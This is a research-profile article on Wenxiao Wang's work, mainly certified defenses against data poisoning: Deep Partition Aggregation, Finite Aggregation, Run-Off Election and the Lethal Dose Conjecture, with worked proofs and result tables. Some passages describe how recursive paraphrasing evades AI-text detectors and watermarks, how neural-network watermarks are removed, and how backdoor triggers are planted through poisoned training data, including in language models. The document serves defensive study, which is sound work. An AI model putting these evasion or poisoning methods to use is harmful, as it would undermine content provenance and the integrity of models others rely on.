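# Wenxiao Wang: career and research on data poisoning and reliable AI agents

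## Who is Wenxiao Wang, and what path led to the PhD?

Wenxiao Wang (汪文潇) is a machine learning researcher who works on keeping AI systems reliable when someone tampers with the data they learn from or consult. Wang earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Maryland in 2025 under Soheil Feizi and became Head of AI at RELAI, a company Feizi founded. Much of Wang's research concerns data poisoning, which means changing a model's behavior by inserting or removing training samples. Wang's more recent papers are about agents, which are language models that use tools and outside information to carry out multi-step tasks.

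The computer science bibliography dblp lists eight researchers named Wenxiao Wang, including one at Zhejiang University and another at Beijing Jiaotong University. The Wenxiao Wang of Maryland and RELAI is number 0002, with Tsinghua University as a former affiliation.

### Tsinghua, Berkeley and the early papers

Wang came to computer science through programming contests. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (2025), Wang thanks a primary school computer teacher for an introduction to the contest coaches and an older student for help preparing for the Chinese National Olympiad in Informatics. Wang then studied in the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate computer science program at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2018, while still a student, Wang interned with Yi He and Lei Li at the AI Lab of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

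The research record begins the year after, when Wang went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting student and worked with Xinyun Chen, Ruoxi Jia and Dawn Song on the security and privacy of neural networks. One problem was how much an outsider can learn from a trained model about its private training data. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), with Wang fourth of six authors, reconstructed people's faces from a face recognition model trained on their photographs. Earlier attacks of this kind, known as model inversion, had worked only on simple models, because searching through all possible images tends to produce one that does not look like a face. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator on public photographs of other people, then searched only among its images for one that was realistic and that the target model assigned to the chosen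 person. The reconstructions improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the previous attack. The paper also proves that the more a sensitive feature improves a model's predictions, the more accurately an attacker can recover how that feature is distributed for a given label.

REFIT also dates from the Berkeley period, and Chen and Wang are equal first authors, according to Wang's home page. A model's owner can train a watermark, a hidden pattern of responses, into a neural network to help prove later that a copy is stolen. REFIT is a general framework for removing such watermarks when the attacker has only limited data. The group presented an early version at a workshop in 2019 and the full paper at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2021.

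*DPlis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) improves a defense, differential privacy, which is the standard way to train a model with a privacy guarantee. It adds randomness so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. Zhang and colleagues had found it of little use against their own attack, because it hides whether a record was in the training data but does not guarantee protection for the features that an attacker can reconstruct. It also lowers accuracy, and two runs of the same private training can produce models of quite different quality. DPlis reduces both of these problems by smoothing the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize. Training then favors broad, flat regions of the loss, where random shifts in the model's parameters do little harm.

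Wang finished the bachelor's degree in 2020, with an undergraduate thesis under Yang Yuan, and spent a gap year as a research assistant in Hang Zhao's laboratory at Tsinghua. The work there led to *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), with Tianyu Hua and Wang as equal first authors. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to represent images as lists of numbers without human labels. One well-known way this can fail is that the network gives every image the same list. Hua, Wang and colleagues showed that training can also fail in a way researchers had overlooked. In this "dimensional collapse", the lists still differ between images, but their entries correlate so strongly that many carry no information of their own. As a remedy, they studied removing the correlations during training. ICCV, one of the main computer vision conferences, accepted the paper for an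 oral presentation.

### The PhD at Maryland

Wang began studying data poisoning only after moving to Maryland. Wang's public biographies give no date for the move, but in the dissertation's acknowledgments Wang thanks Feizi for support over "the past four years", which suggests 2021, directly after the gap year. Wang and Feizi's first joint paper, on a defense called Finite Aggregation, followed in February 2022.

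Feizi earned a doctorate at MIT in 2016 and joined Maryland in 2018 after a postdoc at Stanford, according to the AI Engineer conference's speaker pages. Feizi's research group, the Reliable AI Lab, studies how models fail under manipulation and what can be proved about those failures. Feizi lists robustness, interpretability, the detection of AI-generated content and the reliability of agents among its themes. In 2024, Feizi testified on AI safety and reliability before a task force of the US House of Representatives. The University of Maryland's *The Lab & Beyond* lists eleven graduated doctoral students, four of whom, including Wang, finished in 2025.

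Alexander Levine, who graduated in 2023, was Wang's most important colleague in the work on poisoning. Levine and Feizi had devised Deep Partition Aggregation, the defense that Finite Aggregation extends. Levine was also the second author of both papers Wang published in 2022, one on Finite Aggregation and the other on the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a proposed limit on how much poisoned data any defense can survive. Wang's later work on agents had different co-authors, chiefly Yize Cheng, Kazem Faghih and Parsa Hosseini, who were all still doctoral students when Wang left.

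Wang returned to ByteDance in the summer of 2022, hosted by Linjie Yang, Heng Wang and Yu Tian, and spent the summer of 2023 on the privacy-preserving machine learning team at Sony AI under Weiming Zhuang and Lingjuan Lyu. Wang wrote a 2024 preprint with Zhuang and Lyu on model selection, the problem of picking a suitable model from a large collection.

On August 9, 2024, Wang presented a thesis proposal titled *On Provable Robustness against Data Poisoning*. The talk covered the defenses, the conjecture and a newer idea, measuring an attacker's budget in time. But the biography in the announcement already described the topic as past work ("Previously, he worked on mitigating data poisoning"), and the dissertation Wang defended on June 30, 2025, *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs*, has a different subject. It covers agents that face unreliable references and tool descriptions, and benchmarks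 whose test questions have leaked into training data. Its opening suggests a reason for the change, that language models were turning from chatbots into systems that act with little human oversight. Feizi chaired the committee, whose other members were Behtash Babadi, Yizheng Chen, Furong Huang and Kaiqing Zhang. The dissertation is public in Maryland's repository.

Wang has made no known public statement on AI risk, AI safety policy or governance. The four talks listed on Wang's home page, from August 2022 to November 2023, are all technical presentations of the poisoning papers.

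### Detectors and misleading cues

Among the papers Wang wrote with others in the lab, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) drew the most press, including coverage in the Washington Post, Wired and New Scientist. The paper, on which Wang is fourth of five authors, tested four types of detector: those that look for a watermark in the word choice, neural networks trained to spot AI text, "zero-shot" methods that use a language model's own word probabilities, and databases of a model's past outputs. To evade them, a second AI model paraphrased the text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, up to five times. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the share of AI passages the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%; a trained detector from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%, and the database method's accuracy fell from 100% to below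 60%. Human raters still gave 77% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content. The paper also derives a limit on the AUROC of any detector, which is the chance that it scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text (1 is perfect and ½ is a coin toss). If d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text (0 when they are statistically identical, 1 when they never overlap), no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + d − d²/2, which is 0.875 at d = 0.5. Detection may still be feasible under this limit, because nobody knows d for real language models, and d can only stay the same or grow as passages get longer. Sadasivan and colleagues based their claim that d shrinks as models improve on simulations and rough estimates. The journal TMLR published the paper in 2025, and its practical warning has held up since. In the experiments of *Why AI-Generated Text Detection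 Fails* (2026), detectors with near-record benchmark scores failed on text from new domains and new generators, even without an attacker.

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, a 2024 paper by Mehrdad Saberi, Wang and five others, extends this work to images, again with both theoretical limits and practical attacks. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2023), Mazda Moayeri, Wang, Sahil Singla and Feizi studied spurious correlations, cues that often accompany an object without being part of it, such as a typical background. They sorted images by the strength of these cues to measure and reduce a classifier's dependence on them.

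### Data poisoning and what a certificate means

Suppose that an email provider retrains its spam filter every night on messages that users have marked as "spam" or "not spam". A spammer opens two hundred accounts, sends advertisements to all of them and marks every one as "not spam". Nobody has broken into anything. The provider's own training does the damage overnight, and in the morning the filter lets the advertisements through to everyone. That is data poisoning, and two hundred is the attack size, the number of training samples that the attacker inserts or removes. (Removal counts too: the spammer might instead find a way to make honest complaints disappear.)

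Unlike poisoning, the more familiar trick of disguising a single message, say by misspelling the product's name, targets the finished filter and leaves the training data alone. Wang has also worked on this kind of attack. In *DRSM* (2024), Shoumik Saha, Wang and colleagues built a malware classifier with a proof that limited tampering with a file cannot change how the file is classified.

The provider might respond by ignoring votes from accounts less than a month old, but this would stop the spammer for only about a month, since someone who knows the rule can plan around it. A defense like this may have withstood every attack tried so far, which is worth something, but that evidence covers only the attacks people have thought of.

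A certified defense offers a proof instead. For a particular message x and attack size n, it proves that the classifier would still classify x the same way if up to n samples in total were inserted into or removed from its training set. The proof holds however the attacker chooses those samples, including by methods nobody has thought of yet, and even if the attacker knows how the defense works.

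However, the guarantee applies to each prediction separately. It might hold against fifty poisoned samples for one message and against none for the next. It also guarantees only that the filter's classification stays the same, not that it is correct. A filter that ignores its training data and passes every message is unaffected by any amount of poison, but it is useless. Researchers therefore report the certified fraction, which is the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds at a given attack size.

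A certificate also covers only up to n poisoned samples. If n is fifty, it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will survive two hundred. Wang and Feizi criticized their own field for this limitation in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), arguing that attackers who can, with little effort, poison more samples than the defender expected may overwhelm existing defenses in a short time. The spammer in our example would do this by opening more accounts.

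It is not obvious that such a thing can be proved. Even for a small n, there are far too many possible poisoned training sets to try one by one, and retraining a neural network on slightly different data can change its predictions in ways that are hard to foresee. The defenses Wang worked on avoid having to predict these changes. They train many base classifiers, each on only part of the data, and let them vote, so a poisoned sample can affect only the votes of the classifiers that trained on it. The defender can then construct the proof by counting votes, and how much they can prove depends heavily on how they divide the data among the classifiers.

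## How does Finite Aggregation protect a prediction from poisoned data?

The simplest way to divide the training set is into parts that do not overlap. Levine and Feizi (2020) do this in their defense, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), which trains one base classifier on each of k parts and returns the class that gets the most votes.

Levine and Feizi assign each sample to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder as the number of the part. The result depends only on the sample itself, so no other sample can move it. The proof depends on this, because if they dealt the samples out in order, an attacker could insert one sample at the start and push every later sample into a different part, which would disturb all k classifiers. They also sort the samples in each part and fix the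 random seed before training, because otherwise two runs on the same part could give different votes without any poison.

Inserting or removing one sample then changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up. The winning class loses one of the k votes and the runner-up gains it, so the margin shrinks by 2/k.

Suppose that the email provider trains 1,000 classifiers this way, and that 700 of them call a certain message spam while 300 let it through. The margin is 0.4, and each poisoned sample can take away at most 0.002. After 199 poisoned samples, "spam" is still ahead by at least 501 to 499, whatever those samples contain. The spammer's two hundred advertisements could at worst produce a 500–500 tie, which DPA settles by a fixed rule, in favor of the class with the lower number. In general, n poisoned samples cannot change the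 prediction if, for every rival class,

2n/k ≤ M − t/k

where M is the margin over that rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. Altering a sample in place counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

In the first tests, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs in ten classes, they certified at least half against nine.

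More parts would help, since k votes can never certify a prediction against more than k/2 poisoned samples, but they also leave each classifier with less training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 parts hold about 1,000 images each and 250 parts only 200. Even without poisoned data, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers the average accuracy of a single classifier from 56% to 35% and the accuracy of the vote from 70% to 56%.

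### Split, spread and vote

Finite Aggregation gets stronger certificates without giving each classifier less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, presented it at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It has three steps:

1. **Split.** A hash function divides the training set into kd small parts, where d is a whole number that the defender chooses.
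2. **Spread.** A second fixed rule copies each part into d of kd training subsets, so that every subset receives d parts.
3. **Vote.** One classifier trains on each subset, and the majority of all kd classifiers decides.

With k = 3 and d = 3, for example, there are nine parts and nine subsets. Each part goes into three subsets. Each subset holds three parts, or a third of the data, which is as much as each classifier gets in DPA with k = 3. When d = 1, Finite Aggregation is the same as DPA.

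Finite Aggregation improves on DPA even though each poisoned sample reaches d classifiers instead of one. The total number of classifiers also grows by a factor of d, so one sample still reaches only 1/k of the votes. In DPA, an attacker can target a part whose one classifier votes for the right class and change its vote. In Finite Aggregation, the attacker has to target d classifiers as a group. Some of these may already be voting for another class, and the attacker gains less from those.

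Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. Six DPA classifiers give three votes to "cat" and one each to "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned sample can change a "cat" vote to "dog", which ties the two at 2–2. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve classifiers, which vote in the same proportions, 6–2–2–2. Each part of the data is used to train two neighboring classifiers, and in this example no two neighbors both vote "cat". The worst a poisoned sample can do is therefore change one "cat" vote and one other vote, such as "deer", to "dog", and "cat" still wins 5–4.

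The example depends on how the votes fall. If two neighbors had both voted "cat", one sample could have turned both and forced a 4–4 tie, and Finite Aggregation would have been no better than DPA. The certificate therefore looks at each group of classifiers separately. For a part j, let p_j(c) be the share of the d classifiers trained on it that vote for the winning class c, and p_j(c′) the share that vote for a rival c′. The part's score is

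Δ_j = 1 + p_j(c) − p_j(c′)

A poisoned sample in part j can reduce the margin by at most Δ_j/k. In the worst case, the attacker makes all d classifiers vote for c′. Each switch from c to c′ reduces the margin by 2/(kd), and each switch from a third class reduces it by 1/(kd). Classifiers already voting for c′ leave it unchanged. These reductions add up to Δ_j/k.

The attacker may choose the most damaging parts, so the certificate (Theorem 2 in the paper) adds up the n largest scores. The prediction cannot change under n insertions or removals if, for every rival class,

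(1/k) × (sum of the n largest Δ_j) ≤ M − t/(kd)

In the cat example, the largest score against "dog" is 1 + ½ − 0 = 1.5, from a group with one cat and one deer. One sample can therefore reduce the margin by at most 1.5/6 = 1/4, which is less than the margin of 1/3.

No score can exceed 2, and a score reaches 2 only when all d classifiers vote for the winner. If every score were 2, the left side would be 2n/k, as in DPA. For the same votes, the new certificate is therefore never weaker than DPA's, and it is stronger whenever the groups are divided enough to lower the left side. The allowance for ties also shrinks, from 1/k to 1/(kd).

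This comparison holds only for a fixed set of votes. In practice the two methods train different classifiers, and Finite Aggregation's may not be as accurate. Wang and colleagues expected them to be, since each trains on as much data as a DPA classifier, and their measurements supported this. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the average classifier was right 56.15% of the time in DPA and 56.27% in Finite Aggregation with d = 32.

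### Results on three image collections

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table gives the largest gain they list for each setting at the highest d they tried. Clean accuracy is Finite Aggregation's accuracy without poisoned data.

| Dataset | k | d | Attack size | Certified fraction, DPA | Certified fraction, Finite Aggregation | Clean accuracy |
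|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 95.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 70.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 55.90% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 32 | 24 | 14.27% | 17.61% | 88.64% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 55.35% |

The largest gains over DPA are 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, and clean accuracy stays within about 0.3 points of DPA's throughout. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the gain falls from 3.87 points at an attack size of 10 to 0.57 at 20. A few results with small d are slightly worse than DPA's.

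Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same classifiers, which separates the effect of the new theorem from the effect of retraining. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the new certificate raised the number of poisoned samples tolerated for 38% of test images, by 1.18 samples on average. On MNIST, it raised the number for 58% of images, by about 18 samples.

Increasing d requires more computation. Going from d = 1 to d = 32 on CIFAR-10 means training 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, each on as much data as before, and all 1,600 have to vote on every new image. This lets the defender certify about four more images in every hundred. The combined classifier still gets three in ten images wrong even without an attack.

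### The link to randomized defenses

Other researchers had already built voting defenses that use randomness. In bagging, for example, each classifier trains on a random selection of the data. Wang and colleagues showed that DPA and these randomized defenses are opposite ends of a range set by d. As d grows without limit, each training sample ends up in each subset independently with probability 1/k, as in one of the existing randomized defenses.

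Nobody can compute that limit exactly, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Randomized defenses estimate the vote from a finite number of random subsets, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, and these chances add up as a service answers new queries. Finite Aggregation approximates the same limit with a fixed set of subsets, without that chance of error. Its certificate also uses the votes of each group, while earlier randomized certificates used only the overall margin.

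Fixed partitions also did better in tests at the time. With k chosen to suit the attack size, DPA certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20. The randomized methods certified less than 40% and 25%, respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because the randomized methods allowed for a somewhat more general attacker.

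*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), presented at the same conference, also replaced bagging's random sampling with a hash. It certifies a different quantity, the number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change at once. An attacker may need different poison for each target, so certifying images one by one can understate a model's overall accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues measured this for DPA on CIFAR-10 (k = 50) with a single poisoned sample. Certifying images one by one gave 67.85%, but at least 68.79% of the predictions were guaranteed to remain correct at the same time.

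### Run-Off Election

In February 2023, less than a year after the 2022 record was set, Feizi and three other Maryland researchers improved on it by changing how the classifiers vote. In *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), they point out that an ordinary majority vote wastes information. If the contest is between "cat" and "dog", a vote for "deer" doesn't affect which of them wins, even though the classifier that cast it also computed scores for "cat" and "dog" and may have scored one clearly higher.

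Run-Off Election therefore holds two rounds. In the first, every classifier votes as usual, and the two leading classes advance. In the second, every classifier votes for whichever of these two it scores higher. When most of the "deer" and "bird" voters prefer the right class, its lead grows and the attacker needs more poison. The proof is harder than for one round because the attacker has new options, such as eliminating the winner in the first round or getting a weaker opponent into the second. Rezaei and colleagues bound the poison needed to overturn each round and take the smaller number. In the acknowledgments, they thank Wang for discussions.

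The method works with either way of dividing the data and needs no extra training. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Classifiers to train | Certified fraction, attack size 10 | Certified fraction, attack size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| DPA with Run-Off Election | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation (d = 32) with Run-Off Election | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% |

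DPA with a run-off thus recovers most of Finite Aggregation's gain at the smaller attack size and beats it at the larger one, with 1/32 of the training. With k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy when there is little or no poison, since the second round also counts classifiers that are unreliable on the image.

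Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but nearly all of it comes from "boosted" DPA rather than the run-off. Boosted DPA, which an anonymous reviewer suggested, trains several networks on each part and averages their scores before the vote. With 32 networks per part on CIFAR-10, it certifies 46.95% of images at an attack size of 20, and the run-off raises this to 47.61%. The boosting result is itself puzzling, because the figure after the run-off is only 27.47% with 16 networks per part, and doubling the number of networks in other settings changed the results by less than half a point. The gains at 16 networks, about 4 points at an attack size of 10 and 7.6 at 20, are probably more reliable.

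### Certification in 2026

Voting over partitions is still the standard approach for images, and much of the 2026 work extends it to other kinds of data. Language is difficult because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If poisoned data changes the third token, a certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Many changes, such as a different opening word, are also harmless. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore certify two properties: that the output will not change at all, and that it will not become one particular harmful output.

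Forcing a chosen output can take far more poison than causing some change. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token. Token A gets 40 votes, token B gets 38, a harmful token gets none, and the rest are scattered. Two poisoned samples are enough to put B ahead of A. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to take votes from both A and B, which requires 27 poisoned samples. Ghitu and Wicker used this kind of count to certify an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with real backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger during training, voting also cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is speed, since many models must run for each answer. Training only a portion of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

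Partitioning can also fail when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on graphs, where a network classifies items partly by their connections. On one standard graph with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts left about four labels in each. Even with 80 parts, the vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the labels. To fix this, they generate extra labels and connections for each part, using only that part's data, before the final training. A poisoned label therefore still affects only one vote, and the additions typically bring accuracy back to between 70% and 80%.

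Other papers address attackers who alter the test input as well as the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that a voting certificate covers an input with a backdoor trigger only if the trigger would fail without the poisoned data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes this condition for limited changes to the input by combining DPA with random noise at test time. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) return to bagging and add noise to the training samples, their labels and the test input. They assume the attacker can replace training samples but not insert or remove them. Randomness, which looked like a weakness in 2022, is useful here because the same mathematics covers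 changes to both the training data and the input.

DPA and Finite Aggregation both assume that one poisoned sample is enough to control any classifier trained on it, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it would take to turn each classifier, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, they certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 changed labels with the training data split into 10 parts, and against 173 with 1,000 parts.

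They also found that a single model trained on all the data could have stronger certificates than a vote among models of the same kind trained on parts of it. On CIFAR-10, some of such a model's predictions were certified against up to 1,000 changed labels, while a vote among 1,000 classifiers cannot certify any prediction against more than 500. If this held generally, dividing the data would sometimes lose robustness that a single model already had. So far, the result covers only attackers who change labels, not the insertions and removals that Finite Aggregation was designed for, and the exact calculation applies to idealized, infinitely wide networks. Against insertions and removals, voting defenses may already be close to the best possible if *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right.

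## How much poisoned data can a defense survive?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a limit on every possible defense. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean samples to make an accurate prediction, no defense can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, where the constant does not depend on N or n.

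Harder tasks, which take more samples to learn, should be easier to poison. If a learner needs n samples and an attacker poisons N/n of the N available, then n samples drawn at random contain one poisoned sample on average. The learner therefore cannot count on finding a clean set.

The formal version of the conjecture considers one test input at a time, because some inputs are harder to classify than others. A handwritten 1 is easy to recognize, while 6, 8 and 9 can look alike, so changing the prediction for a 1 should take more poisoned samples. For a given input, n is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner finds the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data, can insert and remove samples, and succeeds if the learner predicts the right label no more often than random guessing would. The conjecture covers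 only learners that learn from their data, since poison cannot affect a classifier that always gives the same answer.

### Two distributions that look alike

Suppose that the data could come from either of two distributions, U and V, which are almost the same but disagree about one test image. Under U it is a cat, and under V it is a dog. A learner that can get the image right in both cases must, in effect, work out from its training data which distribution it has. Let δ be the total variation distance between U and V, the same measure that limits detectors of AI text. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved two facts about it:

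- With n samples, the probability that a learner answers "cat" can differ by at most nδ between U and V. To answer "cat" 50 percentage points more often under U, it needs at least 0.5/δ samples.
- An attacker can make N samples from U look exactly like N samples from V by altering δN of them on average.

If δ is 0.001, the learner needs at least 500 clean samples, and an attacker can make the distributions indistinguishable to it by altering about 50 samples out of 50,000. A smaller δ increases the number of clean samples the learner needs and reduces the number an attacker has to alter.

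The paper applies this reasoning to particular tasks, such as *bijection uncovering*, where the inputs are already sorted into k groups and the learner only has to match k labels to them. This takes on the order of k clean samples, and in a training set of N samples, on the order of N/k poisoned ones are enough to defeat any defense. At the opposite extreme, *instance memorization* has m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner needs on the order of m samples before the test input is likely to appear among them. A training set of N samples contains only about N/m copies of that input, and the attacker only has to tamper with those.

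In *isotropic Gaussian classification*, the samples of each of k classes scatter evenly around a center, and the correct label for an input is the class with the nearest center. The difficulty depends on Δ, a total variation distance that shrinks as the two nearest centers become almost equally far from the test input. The learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean samples, and on the order of ΔN/k poisoned samples are enough to defeat any defense.

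### Better learners make better defenses

Suppose that the best learner for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, needs 1,000 of them. The conjectured ceiling is then on the order of 50 poisoned images. DPA can split the data into 50 parts of 1,000 images, and the resulting 50 votes can certify a prediction against at most 25 poisoned images. If the conjecture held, DPA and Finite Aggregation would be optimal up to a constant factor. A learner that needs only 500 images would double the ceiling to the order of 100 and the maximum certificate to 50.

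To test this, Wang, Levine and Feizi trained DPA's base classifiers with AutoAugment, which uses preset recipes to distort and recolor training images. The new classifiers matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset. DPA could therefore split the training data into more parts without making each classifier less accurate. At a similar certified fraction, it tolerated attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB. Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, since the new classifiers also made three to five times as many passes through their data, in smaller batches.

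The experiment confirms that better learners strengthen DPA, which already follows from counting votes, but it cannot rule out a better defense. Certified nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an image by a vote among similar training images, seemed to be one, because they tolerated far more poison than DPA when the defender could accept low accuracy. If the conjecture holds, such a defense must contain a more efficient learner. Wang, Levine and Feizi derived one, a nearest-neighbor rule that compares the directions of edges in images and abstains when no training image is close enough. With this rule as its base classifier, DPA became about as robust as the certified nearest-neighbor classifiers.

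### Does the conjecture hold?

Wang, Levine and Feizi did not prove the conjecture in general, and N/n can be far too low when labels are noisy. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 flips to identify the more likely side with 90% probability. With a million flips, N/n is about 240. But roughly 510,000 of those flips will be heads and 490,000 tails, so an attacker has to add about 20,000 tails to change the majority, which is more than 80 times N/n. With enough flips, this factor grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair, so multiplying N/n by a fixed constant cannot correct the estimate.

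The intuition behind the conjecture fails here because one false flip among 4,100 does almost no harm. The Gaussian case has the same problem. The proof shows that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ samples, but when Δ is small the true number is closer to k/Δ², so a defense may survive more than N/n poisoned samples. Taken literally, the conjecture is therefore false for some noisy tasks, but it remains plausible for tasks like the two memorization problems, where every clean label is correct.

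Related theory supports a similar limit on average error when an attacker knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training set. The limit depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is, as measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some classifier in the family is perfect, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is on the order of dη. For noisy labels, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee, compared with the family's best classifier, is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors.

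Both are roughly the errors expected from 1/η clean samples and no poison. On the hardest tasks, poisoning m of N samples therefore does about as much damage as cutting the training set to N/m clean ones. A defender who needs the equivalent of n clean samples can tolerate about N/n poisoned ones, as in the conjecture. Easier tasks, such as the coin with a million flips, can tolerate more. The noisy case also requires randomized learners, whereas DPA and Finite Aggregation are deterministic. Hanneke and colleagues showed that for any deterministic learner, there is a noisy task on which an attack raises the learner's error to at least twice that of the best classifier.

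The conjecture may also overrate attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy, according to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). Such an attacker has to use the same poisoned samples against every test input, and samples that change one prediction may not affect another. DPA with 500 parts can't certify any predictions on CIFAR-10 against 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set. Yet the best such attack at the time poisoned 3% of the training set and lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. Stronger attacks may exist, but there is a wide gap between the damage DPA can rule out and the damage known attacks do. The paper also notes that n is hard to estimate and that constant factors can matter a great deal in practice.

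### A test on 1.28 million images

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger dataset, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

A classifier that learns from less data can also be smaller, and computation grows with roughly the square of a network's width, so they divided the width by √k to limit training time. Training 16 classifiers took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized network. Classifying the 50,000 test images still took almost six times as long as with the single network, partly because the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the rest.

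The loss of accuracy was much more serious. The last column of the table follows from the rule that k votes can certify at most k/2 poisoned samples.

| Parts (k) | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top 100 | Most poisoned images a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 52.53% | 97.03% | 0 |
| 3 | 35.92% | 92.70% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.06% | 91.95% | 2 |
| 9 | 23.57% | 86.85% | 4 |
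| 16 | 18.29% | 83.17% | 8 |

Protecting against up to 8 poisoned images in 1.28 million thus lowers the model's accuracy by about two thirds. Little of this drop comes from using smaller networks, since one as narrow as those in the four-part vote still reached 50.72% when trained on all the data. The top-100 results are more encouraging and suggest that voting could work on large datasets if the task is coarse enough.

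Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many base classifiers a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of samples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. This "data-to-complexity ratio" is the conjecture's N/n, but for an existing learner instead of the best possible one. A defender can estimate it with little compute by training one model on a fraction of the data. The estimate works because voting improves accuracy only slightly when classifiers lack data. A single model trained on a third of ImageNet was right 32.88% of the time, and a vote among three such models was right 35.92% of the time.

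DPA can also resist more poison than it certifies. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some training images, labeled them all as one class, and measured how often adding the same square to test images made the model assign them to that class. With 32 poisoned images and a 16-by-16-pixel square, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single network and 23% of the time against DPA with 16 parts. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded at least 97% of the time against both.

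They attribute the protection to "poisoning overfitting", in which a network that sees only two or three poisoned images may memorize them without learning to respond to the square in general. Splitting the data leaves each part with fewer poisoned images but the same percentage of them, so it would not help if only the percentage mattered.

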